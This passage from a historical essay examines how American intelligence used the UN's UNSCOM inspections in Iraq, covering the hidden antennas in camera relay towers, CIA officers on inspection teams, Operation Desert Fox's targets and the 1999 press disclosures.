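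Cameras monitored some sites between inspectors' visits. According to Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections*, an article based on a CIA report to Congress, the Remote Monitoring System had 30 cameras at seven plants that UNSCOM suspected of being able to make chemical or biological weapons. The cameras were meant to show whether anyone had rearranged certain equipment or was using it in a new way. Sensors beside them were meant to detect tampering, and there were 23 air samplers at fifteen chemical sites.

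At first the cameras only recorded. Gellman said in FRONTLINE's *Spying on Saddam* (1999) that they ran continuously on batteries, and that someone from UNSCOM had to drive to each site, change the batteries and tapes, and bring the old tapes back for analysis. A plant could therefore have made something forbidden and cleaned up before anyone in Baghdad saw the pictures. UNSCOM wanted to watch live so that it could send a team while the evidence was still there, and the United States offered to build a chain of radio relay towers to carry the signal to UNSCOM's Baghdad headquarters.

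Nextgov dates the system to 1995. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, an *Arms Control Today* report on Gellman's story, dates the relay equipment to 1996. Both dates may be right, since the cameras worked without the relays.

### The second antenna

A relay tower was good cover for a listening post because it already had an antenna and a power supply, and technicians had an obvious reason to keep returning to it. According to Gellman, the CIA sent covert operatives to install the relays, and they built in a hidden antenna that could pick up microwave communications. Microwave links carry calls in narrow beams between masts within sight of each other, which makes them hard to intercept from far away, but UNSCOM's towers let the Americans listen from inside Iraq.

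The antennas picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their infantry and armoured units in the field, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, which summarised the *Post*'s findings. The agents had also rigged some of UNSCOM's office space. At least two other technicians, whom the US government had lent to UNSCOM to run the cameras, were CIA employees. American intelligence therefore had people both building and operating the system, and UNSCOM had few others who would have noticed an extra part.

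Springer identified two differences from the interception that Ekéus had ordered. UNSCOM did not know about the antennas, and their purpose was to gather information unrelated to banned weapons. The second difference rules out the best argument that American officials had made in January, that the guards' two jobs shared the same radio frequencies. Such an overlap would not explain why UNSCOM's cameras should have helped anyone follow the movements of tank units. Gellman was slightly more cautious, saying of the information that "most of it" was unrelated to special weapons or UNSCOM's mission. But even if some of it was relevant, the *Post* found that UNSCOM had not benefited from the operation.

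The Americans had also chosen to exploit the part of UNSCOM's work that Iraq resisted least. If Iraqi officers had found one of the antennas, they would have had good reason to treat every camera as a threat to their army. The CIA had therefore risked losing a source of information on banned weapons in order to learn about conventional ones. The agency valued the cameras, and in the report that Nextgov described, it told Congress that Iraq had dismantled them and that, without access on the ground, neither the UN nor the United States could easily judge the state of Iraq's weapons programmes. Iraq had shut the inspectors out after the air strikes of December 1998, before Gellman's article appeared, so the article does not explain the loss of monitoring.

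### Who knew

Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, denied knowing of the operation, as did Butler and Ekéus. Annan told reporters that he had "no direct knowledge" of American spying in Iraq and would have preferred everyone working under the UN's name to concentrate on disarmament. Ekéus seemed to accept that the story was true. He told FRONTLINE that whoever ordered the operation had shown "a fatal lack of judgment".

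Butler was more guarded. In FRONTLINE's *richard butler*, an interview from the same spring, he said such an operation would have been wrong, but "I can't know what I don't know". By July he had left UNSCOM, and he went a little further, telling Scoblic (1999) in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* that people had "credibly argued" that someone had added an extra circuit to American technical assistance to monitor extra traffic. He said anyone who wanted to know more would have to ask the US authorities.

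All three men had reason to deny knowing about the collection, since Iraq had been calling the inspectors spies for years. Their denials are still believable because Gellman's American sources also said that UNSCOM had not been told, an account that made their own government look worse. Butler is the least convincing of the three as a general witness on intelligence. He told Scoblic he was not aware that any American agency had listened to Saddam Hussein's private communications through UNSCOM, although American officials had said that he could read the NSA's transcripts. But the relay equipment was installed at least a year before he became chairman, so Ekéus's denial matters more here.

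The White House did not deny keeping the collection secret from UNSCOM. Its spokesman, David Leavy, refused to discuss that point and said that everything the United States had done was to help UNSCOM break through Iraq's concealment. He added that nothing gathered "to support UNSCOM" had served American efforts to change the Iraqi regime. But the *Post* had described antennas with a different purpose, which that assurance did not cover. Leavy also warned against treating the word of former employees as sacrosanct. That was a fair warning about Ritter, but it did not answer the article, which cited government documents. FAIR, an American media watchdog, quoted the *Post* as reporting that spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department had "declined to repeat any categorical denials".

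Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, may have known more than the chairmen did. When FRONTLINE asked Ritter whether the story of the antennas was plausible, he would neither confirm nor deny it, but said he had once come across activity under UNSCOM's auspices that looked like American intelligence collection. He did not think Ekéus had approved it. Ritter took his suspicions to Duelfer. By Ritter's account, Duelfer said he could not talk about it and advised him to "stop digging", because he was getting into national security matters and could get in trouble with the FBI. Ritter then gave Duelfer a page-and-a-half memorandum describing the problem.

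If Ritter remembered the conversation correctly, Duelfer at least suspected that there was something to protect. But Ritter did not say that the activity involved the cameras, and he admitted that he could have been "all wrong" and that Duelfer might have been telling him there was nothing of substance to find.

### CIA officers on the inspection teams

UNSCOM did know that some of its inspectors came from the CIA. In December 1991 it began working with the United States on ways to search for hidden missiles, and the CIA set up an Operational Planning Cell, staffed by CIA and Defense Department personnel, to help plan inspections. Some of the planners belonged to the CIA's covert action branch. Ritter worked closely with one of them, whom he called "Moe Dobbs" in his book. He described such men as paramilitary specialists who plotted coups but also knew how to operate in hostile territory.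 UNSCOM needed people who could organise communications and supplies for a large team that might face armed guards. Ritter said Ekéus knew where Dobbs came from, but "we didn't talk about it".

Ekéus had thought it would be easy to spot an intelligence officer posing as a scientist. But Dobbs and his colleagues were openly doing the job UNSCOM had asked for, which made it harder to tell whether they were also doing another one. In FRONTLINE's documentary, David Kay, the former chief inspector, called UNSCOM's relationship with intelligence agencies a "bargain with the devil." He expected that as the cooperation went on, the agencies would start using the access for their own missions, often for legitimate reasons.

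UNSCOM's main protection was the contract in which each inspector promised to work only for the chairman. But Butler told Scoblic he was "perfectly aware" that members of his staff were leaking assessments and reports to their home governments, and said he meant countries other than the United States. He called this a low level of malfeasance and named nobody.

Ritter's most serious charge concerned June 1996. He told FRONTLINE that the United States was then trying to organise a coup against Saddam Hussein by units of the SRG. That month, the UNSCOM 150 inspection team, which included nine members from the CIA's covert action branch, provoked a confrontation by trying to enter SRG sites. CBS News, relaying a *New York Times* report on the proofs of his book, said he thought the team might have orchestrated the coup attempt. The *Times* noted that he did not prove everything he alleged.

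Ritter himself was more cautious in the interview. He said, "I have no direct evidence," and described no contact between the nine men and the plotters. The nine men had helped plan the inspection and had provided communications, transport and other support for it. Ritter was suspicious because of the timing and what the Iraqis told him. Tariq Aziz had complained to Ekéus about the date of the inspection, and another Iraqi told Ritter that someone was using his team to support a coup. Ritter protested at the time, but later thought the Iraqis might have had better information than he did, because they had penetrated the plot months earlier.

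The claim that the CIA was trying to remove Saddam Hussein has other support, since Vest and Madsen also wrote that the agency had tried to overthrow him through covert action and failed. It is much harder to show that the inspection was part of that attempt. UNSCOM had its own reason to go to SRG sites because it was investigating the SRG's part in hiding weapons. Coup planners would have been interested in the same units because they protected the president, so the inspection and a coup plan could have involved the same sites without any coordination. A noisy inspection would also have put the guards on alert, which might have hindered a coup as easily as helped it.

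This evidence makes it plausible that CIA paramilitary officers took part in the June inspection, but their role in the coup is only a suspicion. The Iraqi government did not need proof to be alarmed. If it knew that the CIA was recruiting SRG officers, and then found CIA men in UN vehicles at the SRG's gates, it had an obvious reason to keep them out, regardless of what was inside.

### Consent and the checks that UNSCOM lacked

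When Ekéus approved the scanners, he knew who was recording and which governments decoded the tapes, but not what their analysts did with anything they learned about presidential security. UNSCOM could have asked those governments to agree in writing to use the tapes only to find banned weapons, kept a register of every copy, and put its own linguists in the room during translation. These measures would have exposed an agency that kept a tape without permission or left something out of a transcript, but to stop analysts from remembering details such as where a bodyguard slept, UNSCOM would have had to give up the recordings.

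The automated system that the NSA ran from March 1998 went beyond the original approval, and people inside UNSCOM could see signs of this, such as the demand for American security clearances and the partial transcripts. UNSCOM could have approved the device for a few months at a time, on condition that UNSCOM kept the raw recordings and let an analyst from another country compare them with what the NSA sent back. If Washington had refused, the chairman could have had the device removed.

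Butler told Scoblic that he had reduced UNSCOM's use of foreign intelligence help in 1998 and had begun to reject proposals that might compromise its integrity. He may well have approved fewer operations than Ekéus. But one automatic receiver can collect more than a team of inspectors with backpacks, so the number of approvals is a poor measure of how much a foreign agency was hearing.

None of these conditions would have revealed the hidden antennas, because nobody had asked UNSCOM to approve them. To find them, UNSCOM would have had to examine the equipment. Engineers from a country with no part in the project could have opened each relay before installation, compared it with the circuit diagrams, and checked it again after every maintenance visit. A radio survey alone would probably not have been enough, since an antenna that only receives emits very little signal. UNSCOM had fitted sensors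 to catch Iraqis tampering with the cameras, but it trusted the government that supplied the relays. Buying its own equipment and hiring mixed crews to run it would have made UNSCOM less dependent on that government, but the commission relied on donated equipment and might have struggled to pay for this.

UNSCOM also needed a safe way for its own staff to report concerns. Ritter sent his written warning about an American operation to an American deputy and did not take it to the Swedish chairman, Ekéus. A rule requiring staff to send such warnings directly to the chairman would have taken that choice away from him. Ritter told FRONTLINE that his silence towards Ekéus was perhaps "a cowardly act", explaining, "I'm American, above all else."

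## Operation Desert Fox and the use of inspection findings to choose targets

On 16 December 1998 the United States and Britain began bombing Iraq in a campaign called Operation Desert Fox. They hit several sites and organisations that UNSCOM had monitored, searched or listened to. Both governments openly cited a report by Butler as their reason for the bombing, but it is harder to establish how far their planners relied on the inspectors' findings.

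### From Iraq's halt to the strikes

On 5 August 1998 Iraq stopped UNSCOM's searches and allowed only limited monitoring of sites the inspectors already knew. In September the Security Council offered, as a compromise, to hold a "comprehensive review" of Iraq's disarmament once Iraq resumed full cooperation. According to Arms Control Today's *UNSCOM Future Uncertain After Strikes on Iraq*, Iraq escalated the dispute when the plan for this review did not promise an immediate or automatic end to sanctions. On 31 October it stopped the monitoring as well. The Council unanimously condemned this on 5 November as a "flagrant violation" of the ceasefire terms.

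The United States and Britain prepared to attack. UNSCOM told the UN Security Council that it withdrew its staff on 11 November and that they returned on the 17th. On 14 November, Iraq promised in writing to cooperate fully, and President Clinton called off the air strikes at the last moment. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), an official British investigation of the 2003 war and the years before it, records that the two governments told Saddam Hussein he would get no further warning if he broke his word.

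UNSCOM spent the next four weeks testing the promise by requesting documents, sending out its monitoring teams, visiting undeclared sites and resuming its searches. Butler reported to Kofi Annan on 15 December that Iraq had not cooperated fully. The United States and Britain had anticipated a negative report and had already ordered their forces, on 13 December, to strike on the 16th. The bombing began while the Security Council was still discussing Butler's report. Over 70 hours the two countries launched about 415 cruise missiles and flew some 650 aircraft sorties.

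### Iraq did not expel the inspectors that December

Butler ordered the inspectors to leave Iraq on the night of 15 December, just before the bombing, although many later accounts say that Iraq threw them out. A UN spokesman said the next day that Peter Burleigh, an American envoy to the UN, had telephoned Annan to say that the United States was asking its own personnel to leave Iraq. Butler had also received advice to withdraw his staff. The IAEA's inspectors followed because they depended on UNSCOM for logistics. The American government did not say that Iraq had expelled the inspectors. The White House's *Text of a Letter from the President to the Speaker* (1999), which Clinton sent to Congress in March, says that they "withdrew".

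The mistaken claim that Iraq had expelled the inspectors spread quickly. FAIR counted at least five instances in the *Washington Post* between January 1999 and February 2000, although the newspaper had reported the evacuation correctly at the time. The *New York Times* made the same mistake seven times before it printed a correction. The mistake was easy to make because Iraq had shut down all inspections on 31 October and refused to readmit the inspectors after the strikes. But it makes the bombing look like a response to an expulsion, when inspectors had been working in Iraq, with some obstruction, until the day before.

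Iraq and Russia saw the evacuation as part of the attack. Nizar Hamdoon, Iraq's ambassador to the UN, accused Butler of clearing the way for the bombers without the Council's knowledge. Russia's ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, said Butler had "grossly abused his authority". Butler should perhaps have told the Council, but he could hardly have left his staff in Baghdad after such a warning.

### What the strikes hit

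General Anthony Zinni, who commanded American forces in the region, had a list of about 100 targets. Conversino (2005), in *Operation DESERT FOX*, an article on the website of the US Air Force's Air University, gives the number struck in each of seven categories. The British government's figures, which the Iraq Inquiry reproduces, divide the targets differently:

| Category | American count | British count |
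|---|---|---|
| Air defences | 32 | 27 |
| Command and control, including broadcasting | 20 | 20 |
| Weapons "security", including SRG units | 18 | No separate figure |
| Weapons industry | 11 | 30 sites "involved in" weapons programmes |
| Republican Guard | 9 | 10 |
| Airfields | 6 | 6 |
| Economic (an oil refinery near Basra) | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **97** | **94** |

The small differences may only reflect hurried counting, but the British figure of 30 weapons sites is far higher than the American count of eleven places that developed or made weapons. The British government almost certainly added in the 18 "security" targets, which would give 29. The British figures alone suggest that nearly a third of the bombing fell on Iraq's weapons programmes. By the American count, about a ninth did, while almost half the targets were security forces, command posts and the Republican Guard.

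Conversino quotes William Arkin, a defence analyst who wrote about the operation in the *Washington Post* in January 1999, as saying that such targets could "cover an effort to shake the Iraqi regime to its core". The official aims were to "degrade" Iraq's weapons programmes and "diminish" the threat to its neighbours. William Cohen, the American defence secretary, denied that the United States was trying to destabilise the regime, but when a reporter asked whether attacks on the guards would do so, he replied, "That could be the consequence." His British counterpart, George Robertson, said more bluntly that the Republican Guard kept Saddam Hussein in power and that Britain wanted the guardsmen to know their comfortable life was under attack.

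British Prime Minister Tony Blair told Parliament that the operation could not aim to remove Saddam Hussein because that would take hundreds of thousands of ground troops. The two men may both have been sincere, since a government can hope that bombing will weaken a ruler without expecting it to overthrow him.

Many of the targets served two purposes. The airfields housed the helicopters Iraq used against rebels and L-29 training aircraft, which it was suspected of converting into drones to spray chemical or biological agents. American officials said that oil smuggled from the Basra refinery paid for both weapons scientists and the president's supporters. The radio interception had already shown the SRG's double role. But a food warehouse that was hit in Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home town, had no obvious connection with weapons. Conversino describes that strike as an attempt to hurt Saddam's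 inner circle. He also calls the refinery the only economic target, so the planners either counted the warehouse under another heading or left it out of the published totals.

### How an inspection could lead to a target

Military planners compile a target folder on the location, layout and function of each site they may strike. Satellite photographs can show the location and much of the layout, but they are less useful for identifying which workshop in a large factory contains a machine the owner could not replace. UNSCOM's inspectors knew where such machines were in Iraq's missile plants because they had been inside the plants repeatedly.

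UNSCOM was monitoring 63 missile-related sites. According to Conversino, who cites Arkin's article, inspectors had catalogued where in these plants Iraq kept several pieces of equipment that would be hardest to replace under sanctions. Planners with this catalogue could aim at particular buildings, and the sanctions would then make the damage last. A later account by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, is consistent with this. The institute, quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, said the bombs had hit a limited number of workshops in half a dozen missile facilities, including the final assembly and production lines of the al-Samoud missile. Iraq had declared all of these facilities to UNSCOM.

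Zinni's rules made such places more attractive targets. He wanted to strike only sites that his planners had identified with high certainty. Finished chemical or biological weapons were easy to hide, so he concentrated on the means of delivering them. Cohen told reporters that a laboratory making biological weapons could fit into the Pentagon's briefing room. Michael Eisenstadt, a military analyst, said at the Washington Institute a week after the strikes began that Iraq constantly moved its chemical and biological production equipment in civilian vehicles. Missile factories, however, were large and stayed in place. American sources had listed about 100 chemical and 90 biological facilities in Iraq, but nearly all of the eleven weapons-industry sites that the bombers hit were connected with missiles.

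The planners also wanted to avoid poisoning or killing civilians, so they left out known weapons stores and most factories with both civilian and military uses. They seem to have made at least one exception, since British intelligence recorded in 2001 that the targets included a castor oil plant that could have supported biological weapons work.

As a result, a plant that Iraq had declared and opened to inspectors was a better target than one it had hidden, and the government bombing Iraq's factories was the same one that wanted Iraq to be open about them. This does not mean that Iraq was bombed for being honest, since it had been obstructing access to information about the al-Samoud missile since August. But an inspected state that expects an attack has a reason to keep its most valuable equipment off the inspectors' lists.

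UNSCOM's search for hidden weapons could have led planners to a different group of targets. To find out how Iraq concealed weapons, Ritter's team had studied who gave orders in the SSO and SRG and where those people worked. Lynch reported that the strikes blew up SSO facilities and the headquarters of the Republican Guard and Iraqi intelligence. They also destroyed the home of Abid Hamid Mahmoud, the presidential secretary who UNSCOM believed was in charge of the concealment.

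Mahmoud's house is the most suggestive of these. Satellite photographs cannot show who lives in a house, so someone had to tell the planners it was his. UNSCOM had spent years investigating him, but Iraqi defectors and exiles could also have known the address. The headquarters buildings are weaker evidence because foreign governments had been watching Iraq's main security organisations long before UNSCOM took an interest in them.

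### How much the planners owed to UNSCOM

Conversino states the case for a link most directly, writing that American and British planners benefited from the "wealth of information" on Iraq's weapons and security apparatus that UNSCOM had gathered over several years. But he was writing in 2005 from published material, and he relied on Arkin for the equipment catalogue, so the two are not independent sources on that point. Neither Conversino nor the Iraq Inquiry quotes a target folder or names a planner who used one of UNSCOM's files.

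The choice of targets was more exact than in the 1991 war. Another speaker at the event where Eisenstadt spoke attributed this to seven years of collecting and analysing intelligence on Iraq. UNSCOM had existed for about that long, but so had the American and British air patrols over northern and southern Iraq, and American satellites had watched the country throughout. The speaker did not say how much each had contributed.

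Lynch was more cautious, writing on 6 January 1999 that it was "unclear" whether the United States had used the intercepted conversations to select targets. He reported the overlap with the bombed organisations but did not claim that it settled the question. His caution and the officials' remark to TIME that the listening devices had helped only moderately both concern the interception. They do not bear directly on the missile plants, where inspectors could have learned a machine's position by looking.

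The White House also did not quite deny that inspection findings were used in targeting. Officials told TIME that they had never misused UNSCOM, but officials who considered targeting a legitimate use could have said this in good faith. An exasperated aide said, "The whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq." That remark could refer to the search for hidden weapons, which the Security Council had ordered, so it does not establish whether air force planners received drawings made during the search.

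The American target list puts a rough upper limit on UNSCOM's importance, because the United States could have bombed most of the 97 targets if UNSCOM had never existed. A third of them were air defences, which the Americans had learned about from patrols over the no-fly zones. American planners also knew many of the leadership and command sites from attacking them in 1991, and airfields, barracks and refineries are easy to see from above. Inspection knowledge would have mattered most for 29 targets, made up of 11 weapons-industry sites and 18 security sites. It may also have helped with some command posts, since American agencies had been listening to the Iraqi army through the hidden antennas.

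American policy after the strikes also counts against the idea that targeting depended on inspectors. Clinton said he was ready to bomb again if national technical means, such as satellites and signals intelligence, showed that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons. Eisenstadt doubted that these sources would be reliable enough once the inspectors had gone. His doubt makes sense if inspections had supplied information that satellites could not, though he was talking about detecting new weapons work, not the December target list.

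Planners very likely used UNSCOM's knowledge when targeting the missile plants. Governments regularly debriefed the inspectors they had lent to UNSCOM, Washington received the U-2 film first, and planners who had to be certain about their targets would have had strong reason to use information from people who had been inside them. A link is plausible for the security sites, but there is little reason to assume one for most of the other targets.

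The purpose of each strike also matters. Bombing illegal missile machinery served the goal for which the Security Council had created UNSCOM, even if the Council had not agreed to the bombing. But the Council had never asked UNSCOM to help weaken the Iraqi government, so using inspection findings to guide a strike on the guards for that purpose fell outside UNSCOM's mandate. Because the guards also hid weapons, an outsider cannot tell from the damage which purpose a planner had in mind.

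### Butler's report as the reason for force

UNSCOM's part in triggering the attack is much better documented. Butler (1998) described what had happened since inspections resumed on 17 November in a letter to Annan, published as *The Iraq Crisis*. UNSCOM had asked for twelve sets of documents and received one, about 64 pages on a missile unit, which did not seem to contain the information it wanted. Iraq refused to return an air force document, found by inspectors in July, on its past use of chemical munitions. It blamed tampering for the traces of the nerve agent VX on fragments of its warheads, although three international teams of experts had judged the laboratory results valid.

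Inspectors visited six places in search of hidden weapons, and the searches went badly. At one, which Iraq described as an office of the ruling Ba'ath Party, UNSCOM had what Butler called "solid evidence" of banned material. Iraq demanded a formal letter explaining what the team was looking for and never gave it satisfactory access. At a former SSO headquarters, the inspectors found that the relevant material had gone, and Iraq would not say where. The offices of the Military Industrialization Corporation had also been prepared for their arrival. Butler concluded that Iraq was defeating the searches in advance and cancelled the rest.

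Butler acknowledged that Iraq had cooperated with most of the monitoring inspections. Hamdoon cited this in complaining that Butler had picked five incidents out of 300 inspections. FAIR quotes a diplomat, described by the *Washington Post* as generally sympathetic to the United States, who made the same point. The ratio is misleading, however, because Iraq mostly obstructed searches for hidden material, not routine monitoring. Successful visits to declared plants, however many, would not have shown what was in the Ba'ath Party office.

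Still, someone else could have given the Council a milder summary of the same month. *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, a section of the Iraq Inquiry's report, notes that Annan described UNSCOM's findings as "a mixed picture". The IAEA reported that Iraq had given it the necessary level of cooperation. This did not contradict Butler, since the agency dealt only with nuclear issues and had few questions left. Annan gave the Council three options: postpone the comprehensive review, give Iraq more time, or go ahead with the review anyway. The bombing started before the Council had chosen one.

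Critics accused Butler of writing a justification for war. According to the *Post*, American officials had secretly consulted him about how to frame his conclusions. Other news reports, citing Russian, Chinese and UN officials, alleged that he had played down the problems when he spoke to Annan and visited Moscow and Paris. Butler replied that his report rested on the work of UNSCOM's experts and "danced to nobody's tune". Norm Dixon, writing in the Australian left-wing newspaper *Green Left*, quoted Ritter as calling the December inspections "a set-up" in which American officials had encouraged inspectors to provoke a crisis. Ritter, who had designed provocative inspections himself, had left UNSCOM in August and so could not have seen this firsthand.

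The order of 13 December shows that American and British leaders expected a particular answer and had forces waiting for it. It does not prove that Butler wrote what Washington wanted, since Clinton could still have called off the attack, as he had in November with hours to spare. Butler knew, or should have known, that one conclusion would probably start a bombing campaign and another would probably delay it. An inspector in that position, however careful, would have found it very hard to convince Iraq that he was only reporting facts.

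Earlier that year the United States had instead tried to restrain the inspections. Barton Gellman, in *US 'tried to halt weapons inspections'*, reported in August 1998 that senior American officials had tried at least six times since November 1997 to make Butler cancel surprise searches or remove an inspector from Iraq. They succeeded every time but one. They made some of these requests on the same days that the United States publicly threatened to bomb Iraq if it turned inspectors away. In an earlier article, Gellman (1998) described a call on 4 August in which Secretary of State Madeleine Albright urged Butler over a secure line to rescind orders while a team stood ready in Baghdad. Iraq suspended the searches the next day.

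Ritter said in an article reprinted by Global Policy Forum that the administration had told UNSCOM in April that it would no longer support intrusive inspections made only to gain access to sensitive sites. By the summer, according to Gellman's sources, it had also withdrawn its commitment to back inspections with force. Officials feared that Iraq would use another crisis to build support for ending sanctions.

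Albright told associates that she had only wanted to control the pace of the confrontation, so that the United States could face Iraq under the best conditions. Arms Control Today's *UN Fixes Sanctions on Iraq, Seeks Renewed Cooperation* reports that she and her colleagues admitted discussing "timing and tactics" with UNSCOM but denied telling Butler how to do his job. Butler said that no member of the Council had gone as far as running operations.

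Her explanation fits the events of both spring and December. When the United States did not want to fight, it discouraged searches that Iraq was likely to block. After November it could cite a broken Iraqi promise and a Council resolution, its forces were in place, and it was ready to act on Butler's findings. American readiness for war therefore influenced where and when UNSCOM searched. The policy was a rational way to manage a military threat, and Iraq's own behaviour had changed the situation between spring and December. A week after the strikes began, Clinton's national security adviser, Sandy Berger, complained that for much of the year Iraq had let inspectors look only where there was nothing to find, although his own administration had helped to stop several searches that might have tested this claim.

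Using an inspector's finding to trigger force in December 1998 also made some governments on the Security Council less willing to confirm later reports of violations. Britain argued that by declaring a "flagrant violation" in November, the Council had implicitly revived its 1990 authorisation to use force against Iraq. Most members had not understood that they were voting for this. Jeremy Greenstock, Britain's ambassador, later told the Iraq Inquiry that his Russian counterpart was seriously annoyed to discover what the wording allowed. Marc Weller, a professor of international law whom the Inquiry quotes, concluded that several states resolved never again to let others lure them into declaring a breach that might be used to justify an attack.

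### What the strikes achieved

The Pentagon said the strikes had damaged 85 per cent of the targets, and the British Ministry of Defence put the figure at 87 per cent. Cohen first estimated that the strikes had set Iraq's missile programme back by at least a year. In January Zinni raised this to two years, because further analysis showed that some buildings had not been empty after all and that bombs had destroyed unique test equipment. The Ministry of Defence settled on one to two years, and thought that the L-29 programme was badly damaged or destroyed and that the Republican Guard would need up to a year to rebuild its facilities.

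These estimates depended on Iraq being unable to replace its machinery. Eisenstadt warned that machine tools and heavy equipment often survive bombing and can go back into service. UNSCOM's inspectors could have checked the machines in the missile plants against their catalogue, but they had left Iraq. Repairs visible to outsiders went quickly. By March 1999, according to Clinton's letter to Congress, the Basra refinery was partly repaired and working again.

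The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, confirmed that several key missile facilities had been badly damaged. But it found that missile work accelerated after the strikes and the inspectors' departure. Iraq spent more money, hired foreign experts and began designing longer-range missiles as the sanctions weakened. The group did not estimate how long the bombing had delayed this work. Its findings are consistent with a temporary setback followed by faster work, so the claim of a one- to two-year setback may have been right about the factories even though it was a poor guide to what Iraq would do next.

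The strikes had little effect on chemical and biological weapons, because the planners had avoided most of the relevant sites. Conversino rejects some people's later suggestion that nobody found stockpiles in 2003 because Desert Fox had destroyed them, since the bombers did not aim at stockpiles and no evidence has emerged that they hit any. A British defence official, Simon Webb, told the Iraq Inquiry that his ministry had studied the campaign and concluded that bombing alone could not reliably deal with the weapons, though he would not call it "conclusively ineffective". Condoleezza Rice, who became national security adviser in 2001, wrote that by July 2003 the strikes looked more successful than American officials had realised.

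About 600 members of the SRG and 800 of the Republican Guard died, according to later reports that Conversino cites. Red Cross spokesmen estimated that 30 to 40 people had died in and around Baghdad. Zinni later said the regime had been so dazed that a slightly longer campaign might have caused a coup, and that nobody in Washington had prepared for one. There is little evidence of a serious uprising. Arkin told Lynch in January 1999 that if the United States had a covert plan to overthrow Saddam Hussein, the bombing had probably undermined it, because security was now tighter and UNSCOM had left.

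Annan wrote in his memoir that whenever officials raised the idea of bombing during 1998, he asked what would happen afterwards and never got an answer. The inspectors did not return for four years. Senior members of the fallen government told the Iraq Survey Group in interviews that they had been satisfied with the outcome of Desert Fox. They preferred sanctions without inspections to sanctions with them.

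## The press disclosures, the end of UNSCOM and the rules of its successor

At the start of 1999 UNSCOM had no inspectors in Iraq, and the Security Council could not agree whether to send any back. On 6 January the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that American agencies had used the commission to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's guards. In December the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, whose rules made such an operation harder to repeat. The disclosures clearly influenced those rules, but they contributed less to the end of UNSCOM than the order of events suggests.

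### How the story came out

*UNSCOM colluded with US*, the *Irish Times* reprint of Gellman's *Post* article, attributed the story to confidants of Kofi Annan. They said the secretary-general had convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped the United States collect intelligence for use against the Iraqi regime. One adviser said that the UN "cannot be party to an operation to overthrow one of its member-states". Some of them also acknowledged that Annan was letting his concern become known partly to press Butler to resign in favour of someone whom Iraq and its defenders on the Council might accept. Annan had resisted advice to take the matter up directly with the Clinton administration. Another adviser said he would rather have the press report it and "let the chips fall where they may".

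The *Post* already knew about the operation but had held back details at the US government's request. Annan's advisers told the paper that the secretary-general was alarmed, which was news in itself. Gellman wrote that some of what Annan had heard drew on classified American information passed on by intermediaries, so someone with access to American secrets must have talked before the advisers did. The *Globe* had Ritter on the record.

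Gellman also quoted a September 1996 memo in which Ekéus complained to John Deutch, the director of the CIA, that UNSCOM had carried out three collection missions since January and had been "denied access to the data collected by these missions". This complicates the story of an American takeover in March 1998, because American agencies were already withholding results in the operation's first year, when UNSCOM's inspectors still made the recordings.

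Annan denied nearly all of it. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), his spokesman, Fred Eckhard, said "We have only rumours" and added that Annan was not trying to make Butler resign. At that day's briefing, recorded in the United Nations' *Press Briefing* (1999), Eckhard said that Annan had first heard the allegations because reporters kept calling his office, and that Butler had denied them when Annan asked him.

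James Rubin, the US State Department's spokesman, told reporters that the stories came from "the 38th floor of the U.N.", where Annan worked. John Ruggie, one of two aides who had been making enquiries for Annan, replied in the *Post* on 18 January. In *Kofi Annan's Goals on Iraq* (Ruggie, 1999), he wrote that the part played by unnamed people around the secretary-general should have been "a sidebar to the story".

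Annan's denial that anyone was pressing Butler is hard to accept because his own advisers had described the pressure to Gellman. He had a good reason to deny it. A source with access to his staff told Lippman and Goshko that Annan could not openly seek Butler's removal without breaking with the Clinton administration, which had arranged Annan's own appointment. It is not known whether he ordered the leak or merely let his staff talk.

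American statements changed within three days. On 5 January a White House spokesman told Lynch that he could not comment on intelligence matters, while other officials privately acknowledged the operation. Martin Indyk, an assistant secretary of state, had earlier told one of Annan's aides that he knew of no eavesdropping under cover of inspections. On 6 January officials conceded that the United States had received intelligence from the inspectors, but called it a by-product of the search for weapons. On 7 January they confirmed the monitoring to Lippman and Gellman, defended its purpose, and disclosed many of the details they had asked the *Post* to keep secret.

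The UN's position also shifted. Eckhard said on the 7th that the latest press reports "tend to lend more credence" to the allegations, according to The Irish Times' *UN must 'act firmly' on US spy charges*.

### How governments and Butler responded

Salah al-Mokhtar, a newly appointed Iraqi ambassador, said the accusations proved to the world "that Iraq's grievances were justified" and called on the Council to act. A Baghdad newspaper run by Saddam Hussein's son Uday rejected any new offer that involved UNSCOM. According to *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999), Iraq had said after the December bombing that UNSCOM could return only with a new leader and a new structure. In the week of the disclosures, it went further and refused all inspections.

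Russia used the news to renew an old demand. The Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Slams UNSCOM Chief* reports that the Russian ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, suggested that the *Post* article justified Moscow's distrust of Butler. A week later, according to the foundation's *Diplomatic Maneuvering Continues Over Iraq*, he called for Butler's dismissal, an end to sanctions and a radical reorganisation of UNSCOM.

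France proposed lifting the oil embargo and replacing the search for old weapons with long-term monitoring by a "renewed control commission", The Irish Times reported in *France seeks to lift oil embargo and control arms*. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reported that the French wanted future disarmament work to show "independence and professionalism". The French argued that any biological or chemical capability Iraq still had posed a minimal threat, which the Council could accept. Annan called the plan a first concrete step, and the State Department found positive elements in it, though Washington still wanted Iraq disarmed before the embargo ended.

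China had joined Russia in calling for Butler's removal before the stories appeared. TIME listed China, Russia and France among the Council members that wanted to replace UNSCOM with gentler monitors.

Butler kept denying that UNSCOM had spied for anyone. He told an Australian newspaper that he might leave when his contract ended in June, and on 4 February he announced that he would not seek another term. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-UK Air Attacks Against Iraq Continue as UN Reviews Policy* (1999) reports a speech he gave in New York after the *Post* disclosed the hidden antennas in March. "Did someone piggyback on us for their own purposes? I don't know," he said. He admitted that the charge was serious, because states would hesitate to accept inspection if they thought someone was "sneaking in through the back". But he pleaded with the Council not to "throw out the whole regime we have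 developed for one flaw".

### Whether the disclosures destroyed UNSCOM

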